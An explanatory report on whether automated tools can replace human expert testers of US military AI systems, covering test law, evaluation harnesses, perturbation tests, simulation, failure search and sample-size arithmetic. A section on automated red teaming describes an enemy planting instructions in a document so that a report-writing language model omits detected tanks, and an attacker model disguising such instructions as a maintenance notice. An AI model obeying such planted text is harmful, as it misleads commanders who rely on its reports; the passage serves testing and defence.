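# Can automated tools replace human expert testers of military AI systems?

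## What testing a military AI system involves

Test and evaluation is the work of finding out how a military system behaves and judging whether that is good enough. In testing, a crew fires the missile, flies the drone or runs a set of images through the software, and records what happens. Evaluation compares the results with stated criteria. In the United States, the people who do this work include engineers, statisticians, range crews and serving troops, and federal law gives some of them a formal role before a major weapon goes into full production.

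An AI-enabled system is a weapon, vehicle, sensor or command tool in which a trained model does part of the work. The model may pick out vehicles in a drone's video, steer a boat round obstacles or rank targets for a headquarters. How much of the testing could be automated has become a practical question. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). An answer has to start with what testers do and which of their tasks the law reserves for people.

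### Why a learned model is harder to test

Engineers who design a gun can predict roughly how it should behave. Testers measure the scatter of its shots at a handful of ranges and temperatures and estimate the values in between, because the gun's physical behavior changes smoothly from one condition to the next. Much the same approach works for a radio and, up to a point, for a program that follows rules people wrote. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, calls such programs "procedural AI" and treats them as ordinary software, with no testing difficulties beyond the usual ones.

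Testers of machine-learning systems have weaker grounds than a gun's testers for assuming that a system will perform in untried conditions as it did in tested ones. Developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs until it arrives at its own procedure. That procedure is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, and they generally have no straightforward meaning that a tester could check. A small change in the input can change the output. Performance also depends on the training data in complicated ways. For example, a model that learned to recognise vehicles from summer images may do badly in snow, and nobody could tell this by reading its parameters. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing of the traditional kind is no longer feasible for many AI components. Test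 teams can try only a small fraction of the possible conditions.

Unlike a rifle, which stays the same after its trials, a recognition model may be retrained within months. For testers, it is then partly a new system, and nobody knows in advance which of the old results still hold. The guidebook lists this rapid change of configuration as a difficulty in addition to the models' opacity, and its main remedy is to involve testers early and throughout development.

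How a model learned also affects how easily testers can judge its outputs. In supervised learning, developers train the model on examples with correct labels, so testers can check its answers against a fresh set of labelled images. Reinforcement learning trains a model to make a sequence of choices in a changing and perhaps hostile environment, and there is no known correct output for each step. A test oracle is whatever determines whether a behaviour was right or wrong, such as a rule, a reference answer or an expert. An image classifier's oracle can be a spreadsheet of correct labels, but a drone choosing its route past air defences may need a pilot to judge its choices. The guidebook's first release left most of the harder material for later editions, including the emerging issues of generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning.

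### Developmental and operational testing

The United States divides military testing into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing takes place during design and construction, to find faults and check the system against its specification. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) describes it as running from single components through simulation to engineering tests of the whole system. Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the item is effective and suitable for combat use by "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. In *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, the nominee for Director told the Senate Armed Services Committee that operational testing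 differs in using realistic environments and threats, and trained personnel who use current tactics. For example, an engineer who flies a drone over a calibrated target board is doing developmental testing, while a tired infantry platoon flying the same drone against a unit that is trying to hide from it is closer to operational testing.

Several organisations share the work. The contractor that builds the system tests it first. The programme office, the government team that manages the purchase, oversees developmental testing, using government test teams and ranges. Each armed service has agencies independent of the programme office that run operational testing, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Air Force's operational test centre. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or Pentagon test office, oversees operational testing but seldom runs trials itself.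 Under section 139, the Director monitors and reviews all operational testing in the department, may send observers and may see any record needed for the job. The Director and staff are independent of the officials responsible for acquisition, and the Director can report views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The same section bars the Director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice.

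That last rule fits AI badly. If a model's behaviour depends on its training data and changes with each retraining, much of what an operational tester needs to know is determined during development. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has pressed the Pentagon to include testers, iterative testing, digital twins (virtual copies that engineers keep matched to the real system) and continuing user input in its acquisition strategies. Henninger likewise favoured integrating the two kinds of testing and considering the office's views from the start of a programme.

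Acquisition officials decide whether troops receive the system, and the law keeps that decision separate from the testers' judgement. *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, bars a major weapon from going beyond low-rate initial production (the small first batches) until its initial operational testing is complete and Congress has the Director's report. It does not require a favourable result. The department may also put a system into operational use before the full-production decision, in which case the Director reports as soon as practicable afterwards. Testers' influence depends on the quality of their evidence and on who gets to read it.

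### The tester's eight tasks

Testing covers very different kinds of work. Suppose the Army wants a drone whose onboard model finds armoured vehicles and marks them for an operator. Testing it involves eight tasks.

1. *State what must hold.* "Finds armoured vehicles" is no use as a criterion until someone has decided which vehicles, at what range, through how much smoke, with how many false alarms an hour, and what the drone must never mark. The guidebook adds that a requirement which is testable in principle may still have no workable test programme behind it, and asks testers to catch this early.
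2. *Design the trial.* The team chooses the conditions, the number of flights, the opposing force's tactics, and how much to leave to simulation. Every choice of this kind is a bet about where the system is likely to fail.
3. *Generate cases.* These are the particular images, flight paths, decoys and jamming signals. Red teaming, in which testers act as an adversary who tries to make the system fail, belongs largely here.
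4. *Run them*, on a computer, on a test bench with real hardware, or on a range with people and fuel.
5. *Judge each result.* This takes a test oracle. A labelled image makes the verdict trivial. If the drone broke off its approach when a bus drove into view, somebody has to decide if that was caution or a fault.
6. *Explain failures.* The drone missed a tank. The cause could be the snow, a dirty lens, compression on the video link, a gap in the training data or a badly drawn marker on the operator's screen, and each calls for a different repair.
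7. *Assess the system with its human users.* An operator who trusts the marks too much will pass on false ones, and one who trusts them too little will ignore good ones. The guidebook's term for the state in between is calibrated trust, and it lists human-machine teaming among the things that testers must examine.
8. *Report independently.* Someone with no stake in the programme has to state whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is fit for combat, to readers who may have hoped for another answer.

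The team moves back and forth between these tasks. After an unexplained failure, it generates more cases and often has to revisit the criteria, for example because nobody had decided what the drone should do about buses. Speeding up one task does not speed up the others. If a computer runs the cases a thousand times faster, explaining each failure still takes as long as before, and more failures are waiting to be explained.

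*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, August 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending public weapons test reports. Section 139 requires the Director to send Congress an annual report by 31 January, with an unclassified version if the main one is restricted. It does not expressly require anyone to publish that version, so the Director could apparently meet this requirement without releasing any report to the public. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is dated March, after the statutory deadline.

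### Three meanings of "replace"

People who disagree about whether tools can replace testers are often using the word in different senses.

A tool may do a task without human help, which we call substitution. Scoring a classifier against labelled images comes close, because once people have chosen and labelled the images, software can do the scoring alone.

A tool may instead save labour by letting fewer people do the same task. An analyst who once spent a week cleaning flight data and drafting tables might do it in a day, but would still have to notice a faulty sensor. Managers decide whether to use the gain to reduce staff or to do more testing with the same staff. Henninger described the second option, telling senators that digital tools would streamline routine tasks and free people for more sophisticated analysis.

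A tool may also do work that no person could do, such as flying ten million simulated sorties to look for a rare collision. This displaces no testers, because nobody was doing that work. It also tends to create work for people, who must check that the simulation resembles the real world and investigate any collisions it finds.

Evidence that a tool replaces testers in one of these senses is weak evidence that it does so in the others. A demonstration that software can run a vast number of cases shows added reach. A manager who cites it to justify a smaller team is making a claim about labour saving, which was not tested. A claim that a tool replaces testers must also specify the task, because within the same programme it might be true of running cases, partly true of judging them and false of reporting.

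### What the law reserves for live trials and for people

American law contains one direct limit on substitution. Under section 4171, an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation, or analysis of requirements, design specifications and other programme documents does not count as operational testing for clearing a major weapon for full production. The National Academies panel quoted nearly identical wording in 1998, when the law was numbered differently, and one of the panel's own themes was that simulation is no substitute for operational testing.

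Because the statute only rules out relying "exclusively" on simulation, a programme may draw much of its evidence from simulation as long as some comes from the field. Congress has sometimes encouraged this. In a conference note reproduced by the contracting site Wifcon, legislators called simulation especially relevant where real conditions are difficult or expensive to replicate, and gave the interception of ballistic missiles as an example. The statute sets no minimum share of live testing. It leaves that judgement to the Director, who must approve the adequacy of the test plan in writing before operational testing of a major programme begins, and must afterwards give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate. Section 139 also gives the Director prompt access to the data behind any simulation that a service proposes to use, including the data for its accreditation (the official decision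 that a simulation is good enough for a stated use).

So the legal barrier to an all-software test is only as strong as the Director's capacity to examine plans and models closely. Congress seems to have understood this. Section 139 requires the office to have "sufficient professional staff", and in December 2025 Congress required the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office's work. It also authorised the Director to bring in federally funded research centres to help with test planning, data analysis and report drafting. All of this help comes from people. Neither section forbids an analyst to use a tool for the same jobs, but the final opinion must be the Director's.

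Another limit concerns who makes the tool. Section 4171 bars a contractor's employees from helping to conduct operational tests of its own major weapon, except in roles they would also fill in combat. A contractor that helped to develop the system may not help set the criteria for data collection, performance assessment or evaluation. Congress wrote these rules with human testers in mind, but an evaluation harness, software that puts a model through a set of tests and scores the results, also contains criteria, including which cases count and what earns a pass. If the company that built the drone's model also supplied the harness, and the operational testers used its scoring unchanged, the company would arguably have set the criteria, though Section 4171 does not address this case.

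These limits now apply less widely. In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress created an alternative test pathway, which appears in the U.S. Code as a note to section 4171. Programmes on this pathway do not have to undergo initial operational testing or write a test and evaluation master plan. In exchange, the armed service must combine developmental and operational testing in a single strategy, collect raw data throughout the programme's life and provide automated tools for collecting and analysing them. The manufacturer's data also count, with a process for validating them independently "if needed". The Director keeps unrestricted access to the data and evaluates them independently, but may not require a particular test plan or approve one in advance.

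The exemption covers programmes that the Secretary designates and, automatically, new ones "relating to software and covered hardware". Many AI-enabled systems seem to fit that description. The rule against relying on simulation alone has no effect on those that do, because it defines a test that they no longer have to hold. They can still be tested in the field, and the Director can still say the evidence is insufficient, but production does not have to wait.

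Congress may narrow this automatic exemption. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its fiscal 2027 defence bill on 15 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Section 211, as posted on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, would limit the exemption to programmes on the Pentagon's dedicated software acquisition pathway, but would leave the Secretary's power to designate others unchanged. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Separately, action officers, the members of the Pentagon test office who assess particular programmes, warned government auditors that the services could use rapid prototyping routes to sidestep legally required testing, Military Times reported.

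Congress has been asking for automated testing for years. A 2019 act directed the Pentagon to build software that automates testing throughout a programme's life, for both developmental and operational requirements. The Pentagon was to try the software on between four and ten programmes and compare its risks and benefits with those of traditional testing. The same provision called for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) "performed by individuals". The 2025 act added a shared digital test environment and a pilot scheme for commercial testing software. Legislators evidently want both automated tools and human testers, but have not said where one should replace the other.

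Weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator are also subject to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires realistic developmental and operational testing of these weapons, and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before fielding. If the way a system operates changes, including through machine learning, it must be tested again. The original 2012 directive called for automated tools, wherever feasible, in regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to see whether an update has broken something that used to work. This is a sensible use of software because the test cases and correct answers already exist. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress because it is the department's own rule.

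Britain relies on the second kind of rule. The Ministry of Defence set out its requirements for AI in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024, and expects project teams to test and assure a system throughout its life. For safety, British practice centres on the safety case, a form of assurance case in which a team argues from evidence that a system is safe for a stated use. No British statute requires an independent test director to report to the legislature before full production, or forbids a safety case that rests on simulation alone. The officials and regulators who review the argument decide whether simulation is enough. The American exemption leaves new software programmes in roughly the same position.

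## How automated test tools work

An automated test tool is software that generates, runs, scores or reports tests with little human work per test. Most such tools can be used to test the armoured-vehicle drone, because its core is a model that takes in video frames and draws a labelled box round each vehicle it finds. The Pentagon began building such models in 2017, under Project Maven. In a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled that intelligence analysts then typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone feeds. Testers of the drone's model have some of the same problem, because somebody has to watch the video to find what the model missed.

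### Evaluation harnesses

A test harness connects a model, a set of data with reference answers, and a metric, which is a rule for scoring the model's answers against the reference answers. For object detection, the harness runs each image through the model, compares the model's boxes with the reference boxes, and returns a score. Many harnesses can also run software that alters the images before the model processes them.

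Much of the work is in making the parts compatible. One developer's model might describe a bounding box by its corners and another's by its centre and width, and a metric written for the first will give meaningless results for the second. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* describes a set of common interfaces meant to remove the need to convert between formats. MAITE is part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of test software sponsored by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

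Once a team has fitted the drone's model to these interfaces, it can repeat the same test on every retrained version, perhaps overnight. This saves considerable work when the model changes every few months. But people have to choose the data, the metric and the pass mark first, and they may choose badly, in which case the harness will apply the poor choice to every version. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides from 2024, warns that a team's starting metrics "will not be the correct metrics for the system".

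### Testing a vehicle detector on degraded video

In a perturbation test, software degrades images with known contents by set amounts, so that testers can see how quickly the model's performance drops. The robotics paper *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018) reported that ordinary blur and haze could expose catastrophic weaknesses in machine perception, even without an attacker.

*How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* works through an example very close to the armoured-vehicle drone. It is by RichardWebster and Veenhuis, two engineers at Kitware, a company that builds some of the JATIC tools. In their example, a test engineer must certify a detector before it goes onto a drone. The engineer is worried about rain on the lens and fog, but collecting real footage of every combination would cost too much. Instead, the engineer uses Kitware's Natural Robustness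 Toolkit (NRTK) to degrade the images and MAITE to run and score the tests.

**Choosing the data.** The Army's team would need labelled video from places, seasons and altitudes similar to those in which troops will fly. Someone must decide what counts as similar and how to keep test footage separate from training footage. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so splitting them at random will test the model on near-copies of its training images. Keeping all frames from a flight in the same set avoids this. CDAO told testers that they would almost certainly get the split wrong the first time and should save some data for later.

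Software can help clean the data. According to OpenTeams' guide *Using JATIC tools*, the DataEval tool finds duplicates, statistical outliers, and correlations that a model might exploit as a shortcut. If every tank in the training set stands on sand, the model may learn to detect sand instead of tanks. Another tool, RealLabel, uses the model's own detections to find labels that may be wrong. A person should settle each of these cases. An outlier may be a corrupted frame or the only picture of a burning tank. If the team accepted every correction based on the model's output, the labels would drift towards the model's predictions, and its score would rise without the model improving.

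RichardWebster and Veenhuis use a single aerial photograph to keep their demonstration small, and they tell readers to use a more representative set of images in a real test. Their detector finds 15 cars, five people, two trucks and a motorcycle in the clear image.

The engineers then add haze in 30 steps, from none to a "haze factor" of 2.7, and run the detector at each step. For rain, they add up to 275 simulated droplets in 15 steps. NRTK offers similar controls for blur from a badly focused lens, a vibrating camera or turbulent air. If a team combined all 30 haze levels with the 15 droplet levels and ten levels of blur, it would have 4,500 versions of each image, a manageable number for a computer.

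People must decide how far each sweep should go and which combinations could occur in the field. They also have to translate the software's settings into practical terms, such as converting a haze factor into the visibility in metres that a platoon commander needs to know.

The choice of conditions also depends on what the software can imitate. Kitware's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists conditions that degrade vision models and matches some of them to NRTK functions. Eleven of the listed risks affect drones in particular or all platforms, but only two of the eleven, extreme lighting and atmospheric turbulence, have a matching function. Shadows, clouds and unfamiliar viewing angles have none. (Kitware lists fog as a problem for ground and sea cameras, although its own engineers reasonably apply it to a drone's.)

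The list does not include camouflage. The Army's team would have to photograph real vehicles under nets, edit camouflage into the images, or use an attack library such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which is also in JATIC. Such software typically changes an image in small steps, each chosen to reduce the model's confidence as much as possible, until the model no longer detects the tank. A camouflage expert must then judge whether an enemy could paint that pattern on a tank and whether it would still work from another altitude.

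The Kitware example scores detections with a standard metric called mean average precision. A detection counts as correct if its label matches that of a reference object and the area their boxes share is at least half the total area the two boxes cover together. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference objects that it finds. Reporting only high-confidence detections usually gives high precision but low recall, so the metric averages precision over a range of recall levels for each class of object. The final score is the average across classes, and a perfect score is 1.

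Because the tool averages by class, the one motorcycle in this image counts for a quarter of the score, as much as all 15 cars combined. The Army might want that weighting for a drone that looks for a few tanks among many trucks, but someone should choose it deliberately.

The reference answers matter even more. RichardWebster and Veenhuis use the detector's own output on the clear image as "ground truth". They explain that this measures whether the model maintains its performance, not whether it can find objects. This method avoids the work of labelling images. However, a tank that the model misses in the clear image is left out of the score, and a false detection counts as a success if the model repeats it in fog. If the model found a truck in the haze that it had missed in the clear image, the metric would penalise it. An Army team could use this method to compare the effects of fog and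 rain, but would need human labels to measure how many tanks the drone finds.

Software can sort failures by how far the score fell or how many vehicles the model stopped detecting, but it can't rank them by importance unless someone has assigned weights to them. A missed tank, a missed truck and a school bus marked as a tank have very different consequences. Another JATIC tool, Kitware's XAITK, helps explain failures with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If the map highlights the tracks a tank has left in the snow, an engineer may suspect that the model depends on those tracks. To confirm this, the engineer would have to find or make images of tanks with no tracks in the snow.

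**Reporting.** A JATIC tool called Gradient generates standard PowerPoint reports directly from program code, but a person still has to write the conclusions. In the haze test, the model's score falls almost in a straight line as haze increases, reaching zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. RichardWebster and Veenhuis suggest reporting that the model copes with light haze, loses small and background objects at about 1.0, and needs mitigation or further training for operations above 1.5. If the decline were exactly linear, the model would keep about 40% of its original score at 1.5. The engineers chose that limit themselves, since the curve has no sharp drop there, and a more cautious team could justify 0.8.

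A formal requirement would make the limit less arbitrary. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a way to find how bad the weather can get before detection falls below a required safety level, and notes that no standard method exists. A person still has to set the required level.

The example also contains what looks like a mistake. RichardWebster and Veenhuis explain that nearby objects stay visible for longer because their depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is, puts the thickest fog at the horizon. But the published code never passes a depth map to the haze function, and without one the software treats the scene as a flat plane. The distant vehicles may have vanished first because they were small. The engineers' automatic check, which ran the test with no haze and confirmed a score of exactly 1, could not have caught the problem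 because zero haze looks the same with or without a depth map. A reader could have caught it by comparing the explanation with the code.

### Simulations and digital twins

Degraded photographs can test how well a drone's vision model recognizes objects, but not what the drone does next. A drone that loses sight of a tank might circle back, fly on or mark a barn by mistake. To find out which, a team needs a simulation in which the drone's actions change what its camera shows.

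A simulated sortie starts with randomly chosen conditions: the sun's angle, the cloud cover, the positions of the vehicles, the number of decoys and the delay on the radio link. The simulator renders what the camera would see and passes it to the real model. The model's output goes to the flight software, which moves the simulated drone. This cycle repeats until the sortie ends, and the team then runs another sortie with new conditions. *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation* (Freeman, Robert and Wojton, 2025) recommends running thousands of these randomised scenarios, a technique known as the Monte Carlo method, to see the spread of outcomes and catch rare failures.

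The simulation produces a distribution of results and a log of each run. People set the probabilities it uses. If the designers make snow a one-in-a-hundred event, a drone that is useless in snow will still score well on average. The designers must also decide how detailed each part of the simulation should be, and their budget usually limits the detail.

Some behaviour is much easier to simulate than other behaviour. *JTA* (2026) examines the test software for ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot used in many drones, including a simulator that runs the autopilot's code without an aircraft. Of the three emergencies the paper considers, the existing tools covered the loss of the pilot's radio link reasonably well, but had substantial gaps for the loss of the ground station's regular signal and for errors in the drone's estimate of its own position. In the ground-station case, a timeout could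 result from a real loss of signal, jitter in the communications software or a fault in the test tools themselves. An engineer has to rule out the last two before deciding whether the autopilot is at fault.

If the drone's camera blurs more at low temperatures than its designers expected, engineers change the drone's digital twin to match. The contractor often builds the twin, so government testers need access to it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that Pentagon policies for the acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely left out the use of digital twins and the other practices GAO recommends.

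The people who accredit a simulation or digital twin compare it with live data and decide how closely the two must match. A twin accurate enough for planning a flight path may be useless for predicting whether an AI model will detect a target under a camouflage net. In its report on fiscal 2024, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, listed a method for accrediting digital twins as still to be developed. Theorists have also studied how far simulator results can support claims about performance in the field.

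The Pentagon is paying for more of this infrastructure. *Istari Wins DOW OTA for Mission Engineering Automation Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) reports an agreement with Istari Digital worth up to $50 million, including possible later phases. Istari is to build a testbed that automates engineering and testing across live trials, simulators with human operators and fully simulated forces. The Pentagon test office is one of several backers.

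### Searching for failures

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on sorties where nothing interesting happens. A search method uses the results so far to choose what to try next.

For the drone, a team could define a margin, *m(x)*, as the model's confidence that a tank is present minus the confidence required to mark one. *x* is the set of conditions for the run, such as haze, range and the angle of the sun. When *m(x)* is below zero, the drone misses the tank. The search program runs a few dozen settings, notes where the margin is smallest, tries new settings near those points and others far from them, and repeats. If the margin shrinks as the sun gets lower and the tank moves closer to a treeline, the program will soon be testing tanks under trees at dusk.

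Reinforcement learning suits failures that build up over a sequence of events. A second model controls part of the simulated world, such as the tank's driver or a decoy, and earns a reward when the drone loses its target. Over many runs it may learn to stop behind a barn, wait for the drone to turn and drive off under its blind side. Designers often add a penalty for improbable events:

*reward = bonus for a failure + log(probability of the events chosen)*

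The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the second model scores higher when it causes failures with ordinary events than with unlikely ones. Without a term like this, it might fill the valley with fog. People therefore choose what counts as a failure, what the adversary may do and how heavily to penalise improbable events, and these choices largely determine what the search can find.

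The tool outputs a list of failures that engineers can replay. This list does not give a failure rate, because the search deliberately seeks out failures and will find far more than a platoon would encounter. A list of 500 misses might contain only variations of the same tank under the same tree, so someone has to group the failures and decide which are worth testing in a live flight.

There is little public evidence that the Pentagon's testers use reinforcement learning this way. *From Data to Decision* (2025), a conference talk, proposed "test planners" that would stress systems inside detailed simulations, but presented them as a vision. The Pentagon test office has built more modest software that adapts a test's design as data arrive. If the first ten flights showed that the drone finds every tank at one kilometre but begins to miss them at three, the software could move the remaining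 flights to the longer range. This would also help in live trials, where every flight costs money.

### Automated red teaming of language models

The vehicle detector takes no instructions in words. But suppose the Army adds a language model that turns the drone's detections into written reports and answers a commander's questions. An enemy might then tell the model to leave tanks out of its summary by planting a message in a document it reads.

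The simplest automated red team sends a stored library of known attacks to the model and records which ones work. A more advanced version uses a second language model as the attacker. The attacker writes a message, the target responds, and a language model acting as a judge scores the response. The attacker receives the score and tries again, perhaps disguising its instruction as a maintenance notice. This cycle can run thousands of times overnight and produces a list of successful attacks with transcripts.

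Before the run, a person has to define what counts as success for the attacker. A simple rule can check whether the report omits a tank that the detector found, but the judge will need written guidance with examples to decide whether the report misleads the commander. Afterwards someone has to read a sample of the transcripts, including ones the judge passed, to find out how often the judge is wrong. Freeman and colleagues recommend that experts review and score a generative system's responses as part of the test protocol. The attacker's range of attacks is also limited by what its designers gave it. It may cover every published trick for fooling chatbots but not how a particular enemy forges radio traffic.

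### Language models that draft plans, cases and reports

Testers can also use language models. Freeman and colleagues, from Virginia Tech, the Software Engineering Institute and the Institute for Defense Analyses, give the broadest account of these uses. A model can draft test cases, data and scripts from the requirements and past defect records. It can build mock-ups of an operator's screen, so that soldiers can comment before the real one exists. It can turn a general aim, such as "test detection in a crowded town", into detailed scenarios. After a test, machine-learning tools can search the logs for anomalies and suggest causes. A language model can also compare a system's specifications with policy documents and flag apparent conflicts, though Freeman and colleagues leave the test team responsible for compliance.

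For the drone, a model given the requirement "detect armoured vehicles at up to three kilometres in light rain" could produce forty test cases in a minute, varying the distance, the rain and the type of vehicle. A tester would have to delete the duplicates and the cases the test range cannot stage. The more serious problem is that a model working only from the requirement may miss whatever it leaves out, such as buses. The model may include buses anyway, since its training data contains a lot of text about traffic, but the tester cannot count on that.

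Freeman and colleagues write mostly about what such tools could do, and they report no measurements of time saved or faults found. Their paper is a small example of the method. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that gathers material and writes reports, helped them produce a first draft from a webinar transcript. This saved some drafting, but the three experts still had to revise the draft thoroughly, and they took responsibility for its accuracy.

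The Pentagon test office, which helped to fund the paper, had begun similar work by fiscal 2024. It had designed a platform to automate the analysis of test data and was investigating the use of language models to speed up evaluations. It had also finished a trial version of a tool that searches and summarises unclassified documents about threats, so that testers can include current enemy tactics in their tests. An analyst could use that tool to find reports of a new camouflage net, but would have to decide whether to add the net to the next test.

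### Monitoring after fielding

Once troops are flying the drone, nobody labels its video, so the software cannot calculate a score. Monitoring tools instead measure indirect signs of trouble. DataEval, for example, can measure statistical differences between operational and training images. Other monitors might track the model's confidence, how many vehicles it detects per hour or how often operators reject its marks.

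Suppose a unit takes the drone from a desert to a snowy forest. The images become brighter and less varied in colour, and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm means that the conditions are unfamiliar, but the model may still work well in snow. To find out, someone has to retrieve a sample of the video, label it and compare the labels with the model's output. A failure that triggers no alarm is worse. If an enemy starts parking tanks inside barns, the model may miss them, but the images barely change, so the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

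People decide how large a change should trigger an alarm, who receives it and whether to keep flying in the meantime. Freeman and colleagues suggest live dashboards that can alert operators or switch to a fallback, and automatic retesting whenever developers update the model. This requires a team that stays on after delivery. GAO surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

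### JATIC and its present status

CDAO set up JATIC because Pentagon programmes were each building their own test tools, and because useful research software rarely reached working testers. The collection includes work from companies and laboratories such as Kitware, IBM, MORSE Corp and MIT. Teams without their own computing setup for managing models and experiments can use its ready-made platform, RAVEN.

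CDAO divides the testing of AI-enabled systems into four stages: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the system with its human users, and the whole in realistic operations. JATIC, the Pentagon's main AI test kit, covers only the model, beginning with image classification and object detection. CDAO chose this scope because model-testing tools can serve many missions, while the later stages require knowledge of the particular field. The officials who built JATIC therefore did not expect it to do the work of an operational tester. They did intend their guidance and tools to take testers with no background in machine learning to "an ~80-90% solution".

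The software is still in use and under development. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page listed JATIC among its resources in March 2026, and Kitware's drone tutorial dates from April 2026. Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract for its part of JATIC in November 2024, and Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* gives the contract's length as one year. It is unclear from public records whether the Pentagon renewed the contract or how much it now spends on the whole programme.

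In August 2025 the deputy defence secretary placed CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Budget documents for fiscal 2026 showed that the office had lost its chief technology officer's directorate, and DefenseScoop described an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. Programmes would turn to that division, among others, for advice on using such tools well, though it is not the JATIC team. Because NRTK and several of the other tools are open source, testers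 could keep using them even if the Pentagon stopped paying, but someone would still have to maintain them.

### MYSTIC DEPOT

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a much broader harness called MYSTIC DEPOT. It is supposed to test any AI system from any vendor against criteria the government defines, and work on unclassified, classified and physically isolated networks.

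DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* lists the harness's parts: a connection to the model, an engine to run the tests, scoring, reports and continuous monitoring that takes in new models automatically. The harness must imitate overloaded and failing networks in a repeatable way. It must also support automated red teaming, "including the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns". A stored library of attacks might satisfy that wording, even if the software can't generate new ones.

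The agencies also want benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that vendors must offer methods for identifying the abilities a mission needs, breaking them into measurable tasks and setting fair baselines with openly available models. The benchmarks must resist gaming, for example by a developer who trains a model on the test questions. Independent benchmarks would fill a gap. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, argued that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks supplied by the companies whose products it is judging. Under MYSTIC DEPOT, the government would own the criteria, but a contractor would supply the method for turning them into scored tasks. Officials would need enough expertise to notice if the tasks no longer matched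 the mission.

Much of the solicitation concerns how well people work with AI. The harness must let subject-matter experts assess workload, usability and mission performance for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. According to the announcement, quoted in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026), evaluators must find out whether human-AI teams do better "than either humans or AI alone". For the drone, one group of analysts would watch the video unaided, the model would process it alone, and a second group would watch it with the model's marks on screen. The evaluators would compare tanks found, false alarms, time taken and analyst fatigue.

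Software can play the video, record every click and calculate the results, but it cannot replace the analysts, because the test measures their behaviour. Working test software would make such comparisons cheaper, so the Pentagon might run more of them and need more of analysts' time for testing than it uses now.

Proposals were due on 24 March 2026. DIU says on its *Work With Us* page that it often makes awards within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant late May or June. By early December there was no sign of a public award. DIU may have chosen a company without announcing it, or the project may be late.

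## What theory says about the limits of automated testing

Arithmetic and logic limit what testers can prove with any automated tool, including the Pentagon's harness, whichever company builds it. The limits come from how many trials a team runs, how closely those trials resemble conditions in the field, and who decides what counts as a failure. Automated tools have a strong advantage in the number of trials they can run.

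### The number of trials

Suppose the Army wants the armoured-vehicle drone to complete at least 99% of its sorties without missing a tank. If each sortie succeeds with probability *R*, and no sortie affects another, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *Rⁿ*. The testers plan a run of sorties and will pass the drone only if it has no failures. They make the run long enough that a drone with a reliability of just 99% would get through it no more than 5% of the time. They therefore need the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the general formula:

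*n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)*

With *R* = 0.99 the answer is 298.07, so the team needs 299 sorties. Each additional nine multiplies that number by about ten, to 2,995 for *R* = 0.999 and 29,956 for *R* = 0.9999.

Testers would say that a drone that passes has shown 99% reliability "at 95% confidence". This means only that a drone below the standard would rarely pass, not that this drone has a 95% probability of meeting the standard. That probability also depends on how reliable such drones usually are. The test would also fail many drones that meet the standard. A drone that fails on 0.5% of its sorties, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 without a failure. If the testers decided in advance to allow one failure, they would need 473 sorties for the same confidence.

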